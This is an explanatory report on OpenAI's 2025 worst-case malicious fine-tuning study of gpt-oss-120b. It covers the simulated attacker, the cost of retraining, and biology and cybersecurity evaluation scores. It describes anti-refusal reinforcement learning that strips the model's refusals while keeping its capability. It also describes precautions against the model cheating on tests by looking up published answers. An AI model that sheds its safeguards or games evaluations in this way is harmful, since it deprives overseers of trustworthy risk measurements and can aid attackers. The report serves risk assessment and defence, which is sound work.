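# OpenAI's 2025 worst-case malicious fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

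## What gpt-oss is and why OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm before release

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025. Both are open-weight models: anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them, and OpenAI cannot recall them. Before the release, OpenAI trained internal copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, and tested how far the copies had got. The company named this procedure malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, set out the method and the results. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained copies stayed below "High", the level in its risk policy at which a model needs strong safeguards before the company may deploy it.

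*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) counted gpt-oss as the company's first open model since GPT-2, although OpenAI had published the weights of more specialised systems in between, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was gathering views on open weights, OpenAI (2024) said it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and published the full weights only after seeing no significant misuse. With GPT-3 a year later, it switched to an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's servers. One reason it gave for the switch was that it could adjust access later if harmful uses turned up, an option it gave up with gpt-oss.

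### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. Training adjusts these numbers. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller one 20.9 billion, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests. The larger model uses only about 5.1 billion of its parameters for any one fragment of text, because each layer routes the fragment through 4 of 128 parallel blocks. OpenAI compressed most of the parameters to 4.25 bits each. As a result, the larger model takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 GB.

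Both models take in and produce only text. They are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. They can also search the web and run Python code if given access to those tools. On general benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b beats o3-mini, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, and comes close to the stronger o4-mini. OpenAI published both gpt-oss models with a usage policy and under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification.

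In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection (trillions of word fragments for gpt-oss). Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from the existing weights, usually with far less data, to change how the model behaves or what it is good at. One way to fine-tune is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. RL works for whatever the grader rewards, so a developer can reward correct proofs or polite refusals, and somebody else can take the same weights and reward the opposite.

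OpenAI's original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone who downloads the model gets the benefit of that run for free and pays only for any training they add.

To build safeguards into the weights, OpenAI filtered the pre-training text for harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and later trained the models to refuse requests that violate its policies. The refusals work fairly well in the unmodified models. On OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output at least 96.7% of the time in every category. On a harder set of long conversations, the figure ranged from 69.2%, for non-violent illicit advice, to 96.7%.

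None of these percentages measures what the model could do if it stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues tested the released model on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, and it scored zero because it declined to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline. Some of that gain came from added skill, but the initial zero didn't measure the model's knowledge.

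### Why a test of the released version says little

When a model stays on the developer's servers, refusals are only one layer of protection. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the provider can also filter harmful queries, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and revoke a user's access. Users who can download the weights can generally remove these safeguards easily. They can also reverse the refusal training at low cost, because it has largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities. OpenAI and Microsoft had previously detected and disrupted state-linked hacking groups that were abusing GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If those models' weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have monitored them.

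If someone discovers a new way to misuse a hosted model, the company can retrain the model or withdraw it. After an open release, the company can publish a better version, but anyone who has the old files can keep using them. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access.

Developers had tended to assess open models in their released form. Wallace and colleagues pointed to the reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, which estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They considered refusal rates a useful signal with one key flaw, which is that a determined attacker will not use the version the developer tested. The attacker could use anti-refusal training, which rewards the model for complying, and people had already published "uncensored"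 versions of many open models. A more ambitious attacker could train the model further in the dangerous field itself. OpenAI tried both methods on gpt-oss, taking the role of a skilled and well-funded attacker.

Before it had an open model to test, OpenAI wrote in its 2024 comment that tests of such a model should ideally cover the different ways other people could alter it after release, including fine-tuning. It later quoted this passage in the gpt-oss model card as its longstanding view. In the same comment, OpenAI wrote that the difference in safeguards between open and hosted models had limited consequences for the time being, because even its most capable models did not rate as especially risky. OpenAI could no longer say that by the summer of 2025, when it was treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, as High in biology and chemistry.

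### What "High" means and who decides

The level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Version 2 of the policy, which applied to gpt-oss, has two levels. High means "capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical, the level above, concerns new kinds of threats with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines both levels for three "tracked categories", and the table paraphrases the definitions of High.

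| Tracked category | What a model at High could do | Did OpenAI maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Yes |
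| AI self-improvement | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No |

The first row uses 2021 as the baseline, so OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with a world without today's chatbots. In principle, a model can therefore count as High even if people can already download others just as good. Wallace and colleagues left out the year when they restated the definition.

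OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether a model has reached High. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, each with an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached that level. No single test is decisive, because the SAG weighs the scores together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has reached High, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees those decisions. Outside experts can contribute evidence or opinions, but only these OpenAI bodies have a vote.

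If a hosted model is found to reach High, the company can still deploy it, but must first show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For malicious users, OpenAI says it might argue, for example, that the model's refusals withstand attempts to get round them, that monitoring catches abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people get access. It is hard to see how any of these arguments could hold once the weights are public. A finding that gpt-oss could reach High would therefore have nearly amounted to a decision not to release it, so the finding mattered more than it would for a hosted chatbot.

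In the framework, OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can bring a model under the policy. It also says that evaluators should match their efforts to the access outsiders will have, giving fine-tuning as the example for models whose weights will be public. The company's own rules therefore called for some form of adversarial training, but did not specify how much.

OpenAI left self-improvement out of this part of the work. Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons: the model was not close to High in that category, and a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to raise the relevant skills by much. The model card gives some support to the first reason, since gpt-oss did not improve on OpenAI's existing o3 and o4-mini in tests of software engineering and of replicating AI research. The second is a prediction that the study did not test for self-improvement. The omission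 probably matters less than it would in other categories, because OpenAI defines High self-improvement by the effect on its own researchers, and the only safeguard it attaches to that level is better security. Both have little to do with outsiders who download the model.

### Timeline

- **15 April 2025.** OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.
- **11 July 2025.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the open model, which the company had planned to launch the following week. Gizmodo reproduced his post, in which he asked for time to run more safety tests and "review high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who heads research at the company according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), added: "This one can't be deprecated." It was not the first postponement, as the title of BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT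 Model Has Been Delayed Again* indicates. Altman did not specify the tests, so the malicious fine-tuning may or may not have been among them.
- **17 July 2025.** OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent, the model it treated as High in biology and chemistry.
- **5 August 2025.** OpenAI released gpt-oss, the model card and the paper on malicious fine-tuning.
- **23 October 2025.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and one of the study's outside reviewers, published a post about its review.
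- **2026.** The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with a changed abstract. In 2025 the abstract had ended with the statement that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* the results instead led the authors to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

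### The two questions

OpenAI first evaluated gpt-oss-120b as users would receive it and found it below the indicative thresholds in all three categories. It then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The first question concerns absolute risk, or what the model makes possible, and the second concerns marginal risk, or what it adds to the models people can already download. The answers can differ because a model well below High may still be the most capable one available for download, while a model at High may add little if equally capable ones are already available. OpenAI answered no to both questions, and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made the judgement on the first.

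Wallace and colleagues worded their questions differently, asking how capable gpt-oss is compared with existing models and whether it advances the frontier in biology and cybersecurity. They also asked how much its scores would rise with stronger elicitation (training, tools and other efforts to bring out the most a model can do), and how easily others could apply such elicitation after the release. They stated that the paper did not aim to determine the final risk level. The paper provides measurements, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made the judgement that gpt-oss did not reach High, and the paper does not give the full grounds for it.

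The two documents also report scores for slightly different versions of the model. Wallace and colleagues ran all their evaluations on a near-final checkpoint, saved shortly before training ended, whereas the model card's scores come from the release version. They described the two versions as similar in capability but warned that the scores are not exactly comparable. The differences are small but can change which model ranks first. On a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores one point higher than o3 in the paper, while o3 has the highest score in the model card. OpenAI reported malicious fine-tuning only for gpt-oss-120b, not for the smaller model.

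## The attacker the study simulated and the training it gave the model

OpenAI could not test every modified version of gpt-oss that someone might make, so it simulated a single attacker. Wallace and colleagues described "a realistic adversary with technical expertise" who has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, knows machine learning well and can collect training data for harmful skills. The attacker also has a large budget for GPU hours, such as a seven-figure sum in US dollars. This attacker can do substantial further training on a finished model, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build one of gpt-oss's quality from scratch.

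Simulating a strong attacker saves work because if that attacker cannot get the model to High, a weaker one starting from the same weights presumably cannot either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider the distribution of modified versions, and treats worst-case tests of adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. A worst case can stand in for that distribution only if no attacker outside the threat model could make the model more dangerous, so the attackers OpenAI left out matter more than the ones it included.

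There is some tension in how the study describes its attacker. Wallace and colleagues called the adversary realistic, but to estimate what "the most sophisticated actors" could do, they used OpenAI's most effective internal RL techniques, which hardly anyone outside a leading AI company has. They also assumed that the attacker could not train a model from scratch, which excludes more sophisticated actors, such as a government programme or rival company that can train its own models.

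OpenAI's description of the attacker also has gaps. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that many developers barely describe the attackers they have in mind. The AI company Magic gave one of the more concrete descriptions, a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Zhang proposes six attributes for such profiles: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI specifies its attacker's technical skill, infrastructure and money fairly clearly. It only implies knowledge of biology, by assuming the attacker can collect the right data, and it doesn't specify how many people take part or how long they have. The missing time limit is probably the most important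 gap, because a group with a year could try many training recipes and learn from each without spending more than a few million dollars.

### Could this attacker have trained gpt-oss from scratch?

Readers can check the computing half of OpenAI's limit using the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b and the hourly price of renting an H100. Rental prices were falling quickly in 2025. Amazon's cloud business cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by up to 45% from 1 June, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). IntuitionLabs (2025), a consultancy, put the on-demand price late that year at about $3 to $4 an hour from large cloud companies and $1.49 to $2.99 from smaller ones. One-year contracts cost as little as $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.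 For the summer of the release, $2 to $3 an hour is a reasonable guess.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis for the price | Cost of 2.1 million hours | Share of the run that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 | Cheapest small provider, late 2025 (IntuitionLabs) | $3.1 million | 32% |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $3.6 million | 28% |
| $2.00 | Illustrative, mid-2025 | $4.2 million | 24% |
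| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $4.9 million | 20% |
| $3.00 | Illustrative, mid-2025 | $6.3 million | 16% |
| $4.00 | Large cloud company, late 2025 (IntuitionLabs) | $8.4 million | 12% |

Every total in the table is seven figures. An attacker with a budget in the upper part of OpenAI's range could have paid for the whole run. At $2 to $3 an hour, $1 million would have covered between a sixth and a quarter of it. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed just over a tenth as many hours, so its run would have cost about half a million dollars.

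The answer would have been different a few months earlier, at least at list prices. If Amazon charged $3 to $4 an hour after a cut of about 44%, it charged roughly $5.40 to $7.10 before, and 2.1 million hours would have cost $11 million to $15 million. So OpenAI's assumption about computing power may have been sound for a customer of a large cloud company in the spring but out of date by August, although a careful buyer could probably have found cheaper hours all along.

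If the attacker could afford the computing, the limit must rest on other obstacles. The 2.1 million GPU-hours appear in the model card's account of pre-training, so the figure may not include post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and use tools. It presumably also excludes failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries. The attacker would have to gather and filter the pre-training text and keep a large cluster running, since a run of this size would take 1,000 GPUs almost three months. Renting that many GPUs is not always possible. SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out across all GPU types in early 2026. OpenAI had already given the attacker knowledge of machine learning and strong RL infrastructure, so the expertise it lacks must be mainly experience with pre-training. That seems a fair assumption about a small criminal group, but a weaker one about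 a well-funded company.

The release of gpt-oss could help even some attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch. A group with $20 million could download gpt-oss for free and spend the whole sum on further training, which might produce a much more capable model than it could build alone. OpenAI did not measure how much the release would help such a group. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), a paper on protecting part of an open model against tampering, justifies its own low-budget attacker by arguing that someone with far greater resources could train or heavily rework a separate harmful model, which makes protecting the released one less relevant. Applied to gpt-oss, that argument works only for attackers who would be satisfied with a model about as good as gpt-oss.

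OpenAI has not published how much computing its malicious fine-tuning used. Wallace and colleagues plotted biology scores against the number of training steps but did not convert the steps into GPU hours or dollars. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the runs used most of the attacker's budget or a small fraction of it, which makes it harder to judge whether the training went far enough. METR, one of the outside reviewers, had asked OpenAI to clarify the computing power, expertise and data it assumed for "low-resource actors". A seven-figure budget is low only in comparison with those of AI companies. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had added the clarification and flagged cost estimates for follow-up.

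### An expert attacker and a threshold about novices

Whether a model is rated High in biology and chemistry depends on how much it helps novices. The simulated attacker runs reinforcement learning at scale and collects specialist data, so OpenAI seems at first to have tested for someone more skilled than the people the rating concerns.

Separating the two kinds of expertise removes part of the mismatch, because a team of machine-learning engineers with a basic grounding in biology would be experts in one field and novices in the other. Wallace and colleagues did not rely on this distinction. In a footnote, they conceded that building some of the biology datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice would have, and argued that this helps to estimate an "upper bound" on the help novices could get. By this reasoning, the fine-tuned model is better than any that novices could make themselves,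 so if it falls short of High, theirs would too.

But a novice could use a model that an expert had already trained. The expert could do the training once and put the weights online, as people already do with "uncensored" models, and the novice could download them without needing a dataset, an RL system or a budget. If someone shared a version trained for biological harm, the study's fine-tuned model would directly show what a novice could have on their own computer, and calling it an upper bound would be too reassuring. One party would also pay the seven-figure cost for everyone who downloads the result. Wallace and colleagues did not explicitly describe this route, but it is the clearest reason for testing an expert's model against a threshold about novices.

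Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's concern about "novice uplift", but in a post on preparing for future AI capabilities in biology, OpenAI also mentioned models that might help highly skilled actors create bioweapons. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines the High level in biology by what a model enables novices to do, and the Critical level partly by whether it enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats. A model that only helped experts produce known threats faster would meet neither definition.

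The simulated attacker fits the High threshold much better in cybersecurity, where the threshold does not depend on who carries out an attack. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations, and such a group could plausibly both train the model and use it.

METR pointed out that someone with more resources than the simulated attacker might raise the model's dual-use capabilities, by accident or on purpose. This case falls outside the threat model, and OpenAI had not asked METR to assess it. METR's example was a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on. The start-up would need no bad intentions, and it might well have better laboratory data than OpenAI collected. Wallace and colleagues recognised that training for general science can produce dangerous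 skills as a by-product, so the threat model does cover benign training, but only up to a seven-figure budget. This is probably the hardest exclusion to defend, because a company would have a commercial reason to do the work and the Apache licence allows it.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first gave the model anti-refusal training as an additional stage of RL. After what Wallace and colleagues called mild tuning of the hyperparameters (settings such as how strongly each round of training changes the weights), this approach could reduce refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while maintaining scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the same process to make internal "helpful-only" versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent.

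The scores on general benchmarks matter because an incoherent model is no use to an attacker, even if it complies with harmful requests. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences against malicious fine-tuning, counts a defence as working if it stops the attacker from getting a model that both complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability. By that standard, gpt-oss's refusal training was no defence against an attacker of this kind, since OpenAI could remove the refusals and keep the capability.

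The step is also cheap compared with the budget OpenAI imagined. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful RL, estimates that turning a raw pre-trained model into a harmful assistant takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. That is about 270 to 1,400 times as much as fine-tuning an already aligned model for harm, so the fine-tuning attacks took only about two GPU-hours. An attacker with $1 million can rent more than 300,000 GPU-hours at $3 each. Those attacks were academic experiments, and a model as large as gpt-oss-120b would need more compute, but much of the money would be left for training in biology or cybersecurity.

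OpenAI also tested a version of gpt-oss that had received only the anti-refusal training. Comparing the released model with this version gives an idea of how much refusals lower its scores. Any further gain in the biology or cybersecurity version should come from that version's additional training and tools.

### Why OpenAI used reinforcement learning

Most earlier work on training open models not to refuse requests used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI concentrated on RL, which it called "the most apt technical approach" in the model card. It explained that its own RL system, which it used to train its o-series reasoning models, adds new capabilities while preserving the way the model reasons.

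Imitation also requires good worked examples, and for a difficult task in biology or hacking, somebody has to produce them, preferably with the intermediate reasoning. RL needs only tasks and a grader. This suits work with tools, where two successful attempts may use quite different searches or commands.

Wallace and colleagues tried two versions of supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity, and neither helped. In the first, they trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal model that preceded o3. In the second, they had gpt-oss reword the solutions before training, so that the examples would be closer to its own way of writing.

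gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks before release, so the researchers did not expect more RL to greatly change its general ability. They looked instead for targeted improvements in the two dangerous fields. They used the highest reasoning setting throughout.

### The biology training

The biology training combined a web browser with specialist data. OpenAI had already taught gpt-oss to browse, but it trained this skill further because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. In each attempt, the model alternated between writing out its reasoning, sending a request to the browser and reading what came back. Wallace and colleagues listed five sources of data:

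- **Public question sets.** These were the biology questions from GPQA, the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP (a test of knowledge with potential for misuse), the cloning exercises from LAB-Bench (a test of skills used in biological research) and BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols.
- **Internal sets.** OpenAI used a translation set for biology, multiple-choice questions in organic chemistry, and a brainstorming set on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It created the brainstorming set with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work.
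- **A synthetic set of faulty protocols.** OpenAI took existing laboratory protocols from the internet, had o3 insert errors on purpose and trained gpt-oss to identify them.
- **Browsing tasks.** These came from the training of Deep Research, OpenAI's product for extended web research.
- **The anti-refusal data.** OpenAI mixed this in as well, so the biology model also learned to comply.

In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the model trailed human experts most at debugging protocols. METR recommended training on data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of that skill, and OpenAI added a synthetic set of protocols in which o3 had planted errors. o3 had itself scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but planting an error is easier than finding one, so a model can write exercises that it could not reliably solve. A more serious worry is that the set includes only the kinds of error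 o3 can come up with. Real laboratory experiments also fail for reasons that nobody wrote into the protocol, and this set would give the model little practice with those.

Much of the rest consists of questions with known answers. These suit RL because a grader can mark them automatically, but they resemble an exam more than a laboratory project. ProtocolQA comes from LAB-Bench, the same benchmark as the cloning exercises. OpenAI trained on one part of the benchmark and kept another for testing, so the model had practised on related material but not, as far as the list shows, on the test questions. Wallace and colleagues described the data overall as relatively small-scale but did not publish the size of each source or its share of the mix.

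An outside attacker would have had different training data. Anyone can download the public question sets, but the Gryphon material and the Deep Research tasks belong to OpenAI, and recreating them would take time and specialists. This probably gave the simulated attacker an advantage over a real one with the same budget. However, a real attacker might also have had data that OpenAI lacked, as METR's start-up would.

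### The cybersecurity training

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), in which the player exploits a specially prepared system to recover a hidden string, the flag. They suit RL well because an attempt either produces the right string or doesn't. Wallace and colleagues took public challenges from competitions and sorted them into high-school, collegiate, professional and uncategorised groups. They trained on the 264 challenges outside the professional group and saved the professional ones for the final test.

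The model typed commands in a terminal inside an isolated software container with common security-testing tools. It reasoned, issued a command, read the output and repeated the process, and it could also use a web browser. The team decided when to stop training by tracking the model's scores on Cybench, another public collection of security challenges, after removing the ones that overlapped with their own sets. This standard precaution, called early stopping, uses results on unfamiliar puzzles to detect when a model starts to memorise its training puzzles, which can happen if it trains too long on a few hundred of them.

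The 264 challenges covered cryptography, web applications, digital forensics, the exploitation of compiled programs and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Wallace and colleagues described the coverage as strong in cryptography but acknowledged that it included no real-world zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker does not yet know about. The challenges therefore differed considerably from the hardened targets in the definition of High. The training also had no equivalent of the specialist material OpenAI had built for biology. The model card describes the cybersecurity model's field-specific data only as capture-the-flag environments.

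### Keeping the model from looking up the answers

A model with a browser can look up the answers to CTF challenges, because people publish solutions after a competition ends and a search for the challenge's name will often find them. If this happens in training, the model is rewarded for finding the solution page and learns to do that again. A test score the model gets this way is a poor measure of its skill.

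OpenAI used o3 with a browser to list every domain that held solutions or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times to make the list comprehensive, and blocked those domains. It also blocked any page that contained the correct flag or the challenge's name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. Wallace and colleagues reported seeing no instance of the model using its browser to cheat.

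OpenAI took similar precautions in the biology tests. For ProtocolQA and a test of virology troubleshooting, it filtered out results from a list of blocked domains, ran a classifier over the browsing transcripts to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged transcript. The reviewers would not have seen any cheating that the classifier missed. After the outside review, OpenAI also reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist to make the comparison between the two models consistent.

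One of the sites OpenAI blocked was protocols.io, where scientists publish their laboratory methods. OpenAI had good reason to block it, because ProtocolQA questions introduce errors into published protocols, and anyone who finds the original can spot the change. But a real attacker could use the site, and it makes sense to compare a failed procedure with the published version. The score with blocking is therefore a better measure of the model's own troubleshooting skill, but it may understate what a person could do with the model and an ordinary internet connection. This is less of a problem for CTFs, because real targets seldom have published solutions.

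### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

In a short passage on responsible disclosure, Wallace and colleagues addressed the risk that their paper could help someone make a model more dangerous. They shared only high-level details, such as their use of RL to reduce refusals and to train the model with a browser, and judged that the benefits of openness about the process outweighed the risk. Their case is fairly strong for the anti-refusal training, because other researchers had been publishing ways to remove refusals for years. For the biology training, they named the types of data and the public datasets but did not release the internal datasets, synthetic protocols or training settings.

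OpenAI also withheld the fine-tuned weights. This was the more important decision, because an attacker who had the weights would not have needed the expertise and money that the threat model assumes. Publishing them would have put OpenAI in the role of the expert who trains a dangerous model and gives it to novices.

The secrecy makes the study harder to check. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang received non-public details of the datasets and methods for their review, but other readers cannot rerun the training. Zhang writes that opacity in AI evaluations generally may reduce the spread of hazardous information but complicates independent verification and comparison between studies. The secrecy also makes the paper less useful as guidance for other developers, which Wallace and colleagues hoped it would provide. Another company could copy the general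 plan but would have to work out for itself how much data and computing a serious attempt requires. OpenAI could have published the total GPU hours without giving an attacker much help, and readers could then have compared the effort it made with the budget it had assumed.

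## How the biology model was tested and what it scored

OpenAI tested the biology model with written questions. It reported no trial in which novices worked with the model or anyone used its advice in a laboratory. Most of the tests were proxy evaluations, which use harmless questions to measure a skill that an attacker would also need. Wallace and colleagues ran four tests that OpenAI had built or adapted, and reported results on four more from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The fine-tuned model did well on questions about biological knowledge but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had trained it for that task.

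OpenAI compared the model's scores with baselines from human experts, including their median score, their 80th percentile score and a consensus score. To calculate the consensus score, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them. A consensus usually scores higher than most of the individuals behind it, because people who don't know an answer tend to make different mistakes.

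The table shows gpt-oss's scores, in percent, at each stage of its training. The original model refuses harmful requests. The next version had anti-refusal training, the one after that could also browse the web, and the fully tuned version was also trained on the specialist biology data. For comparison, OpenAI tested a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse and can browse.

| Test | Original | Anti-refusal | Anti-refusal and browsing | Fully tuned | o3 | Expert baselines |
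|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (see below) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |

Wallace and colleagues published the model scores as bar charts. The figures here come from an automated summary of their conference paper, so the decimals may not be exact. They also disagree with the paper's text in at least one place. According to the text, the fully tuned model scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three tests. The figures here put o3 ahead on all four, and the model card also names o3 as the top scorer on Tacit Knowledge. The paper's statement may be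 left over from an earlier run. Either way, the two models are about equal on that test, and o3 is clearly better at ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench.

### Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Each ProtocolQA question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes what went wrong when someone followed it, and asks how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the questions as multiple choice. OpenAI removed the options from 108 of them, so the model must write a short answer, which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, grades. The open format is harder and more realistic, since a failed experiment doesn't come with a list of possible causes.

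Nineteen scientists took the same test, all with PhDs and more than a year of "wet lab" experience, meaning hands-on work with chemicals and biological material. Their median score was 42%. OpenAI also gave a higher baseline of 54%, which it described as the experts' consensus in the model card but as the 80th-percentile expert's score in the paper. The paper's description seems more likely to be right, because the most common answer is much harder to identify when people write short answers in their own words than when they choose from fixed options.

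The fully tuned gpt-oss answered about 30 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions correctly. The median expert got about 45, and o3 came close with about 42. Refusals don't explain gpt-oss's lower score, because OpenAI checked that it never refused a question.

The original protocols in this test are public, so a model may have read the correct version in pre-training and could then spot the change from memory. After outside reviewers asked for a test without this problem, OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench. It asked scientists to write out protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. If a protocol came from a publication, the scientist had to change at least several steps significantly. The scientist then wrote three questions per protocol. Each question introduced a mistake in carrying out a step, such as homogenising a tissue sample the wrong way, and described the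 failed result.

The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. After they checked each other's work, OpenAI kept 52 protocols, with 156 questions in total. It tested the human baseline group and the models on the same 52 questions, one from each protocol. The baseline group was twelve other PhD scientists with backgrounds in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. OpenAI adopted their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold.

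Even the better experts got nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong. This is understandable, because someone from another laboratory has to guess at quirks that a protocol's author knows. A model that scored 36.4% would match a good outside expert. Replacing one or two participants could also have moved this baseline by several points, since the 80th percentile in a group of twelve is close to the third-best score.

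Each of the 52 questions is worth 1.9 percentage points. The fully tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%, or about 13 questions, and would have needed 19 to reach the threshold. o3 was only about two questions short, and it is hard to put much weight on a margin that small. But gpt-oss trailed the experts by 11 points here and by 14 to 26 points on ProtocolQA, so it did poorly at this kind of work on two tests from different sources.

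### Knowledge that people rarely write down

OpenAI made the Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that also helped with some of the training data. Its multiple-choice questions cover all five of OpenAI's stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon and OpenAI chose points where a lack of practical know-how would hold someone up. To answer the tacit-knowledge questions, a person might have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. The troubleshooting questions are meant for people who have tried the procedure themselves. OpenAI never published the questions, so models cannot have memorised them from the web.

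The experts held PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or a similar field and had at least a year of wet-lab experience. Their consensus answers, taken by vote, scored 80%, while the 80th-percentile individual scored 63%. All versions of gpt-oss scored between those two numbers, so even the original model, before any training for harm, beat four out of five experts.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 69% on a test described the same way, when it answered each question ten times and its most common answer counted. If OpenAI left the questions unchanged, GPT-4o had also passed the 80th-percentile expert a year earlier, so it would be hard to treat that result as a sign of anything exceptional in gpt-oss.

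The web browser raised the score on this test by more than eight points, its largest effect on any of the four tests. This is odd because the answers are supposed to be known only to people with experience. Some of them are probably online, or a model can find enough related information there to rule out the wrong options. A person in a laboratory would not have a list of options, so the score of 76% probably overstates how often the model could supply the missing know-how without one.

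### Long-form questions about biological threats

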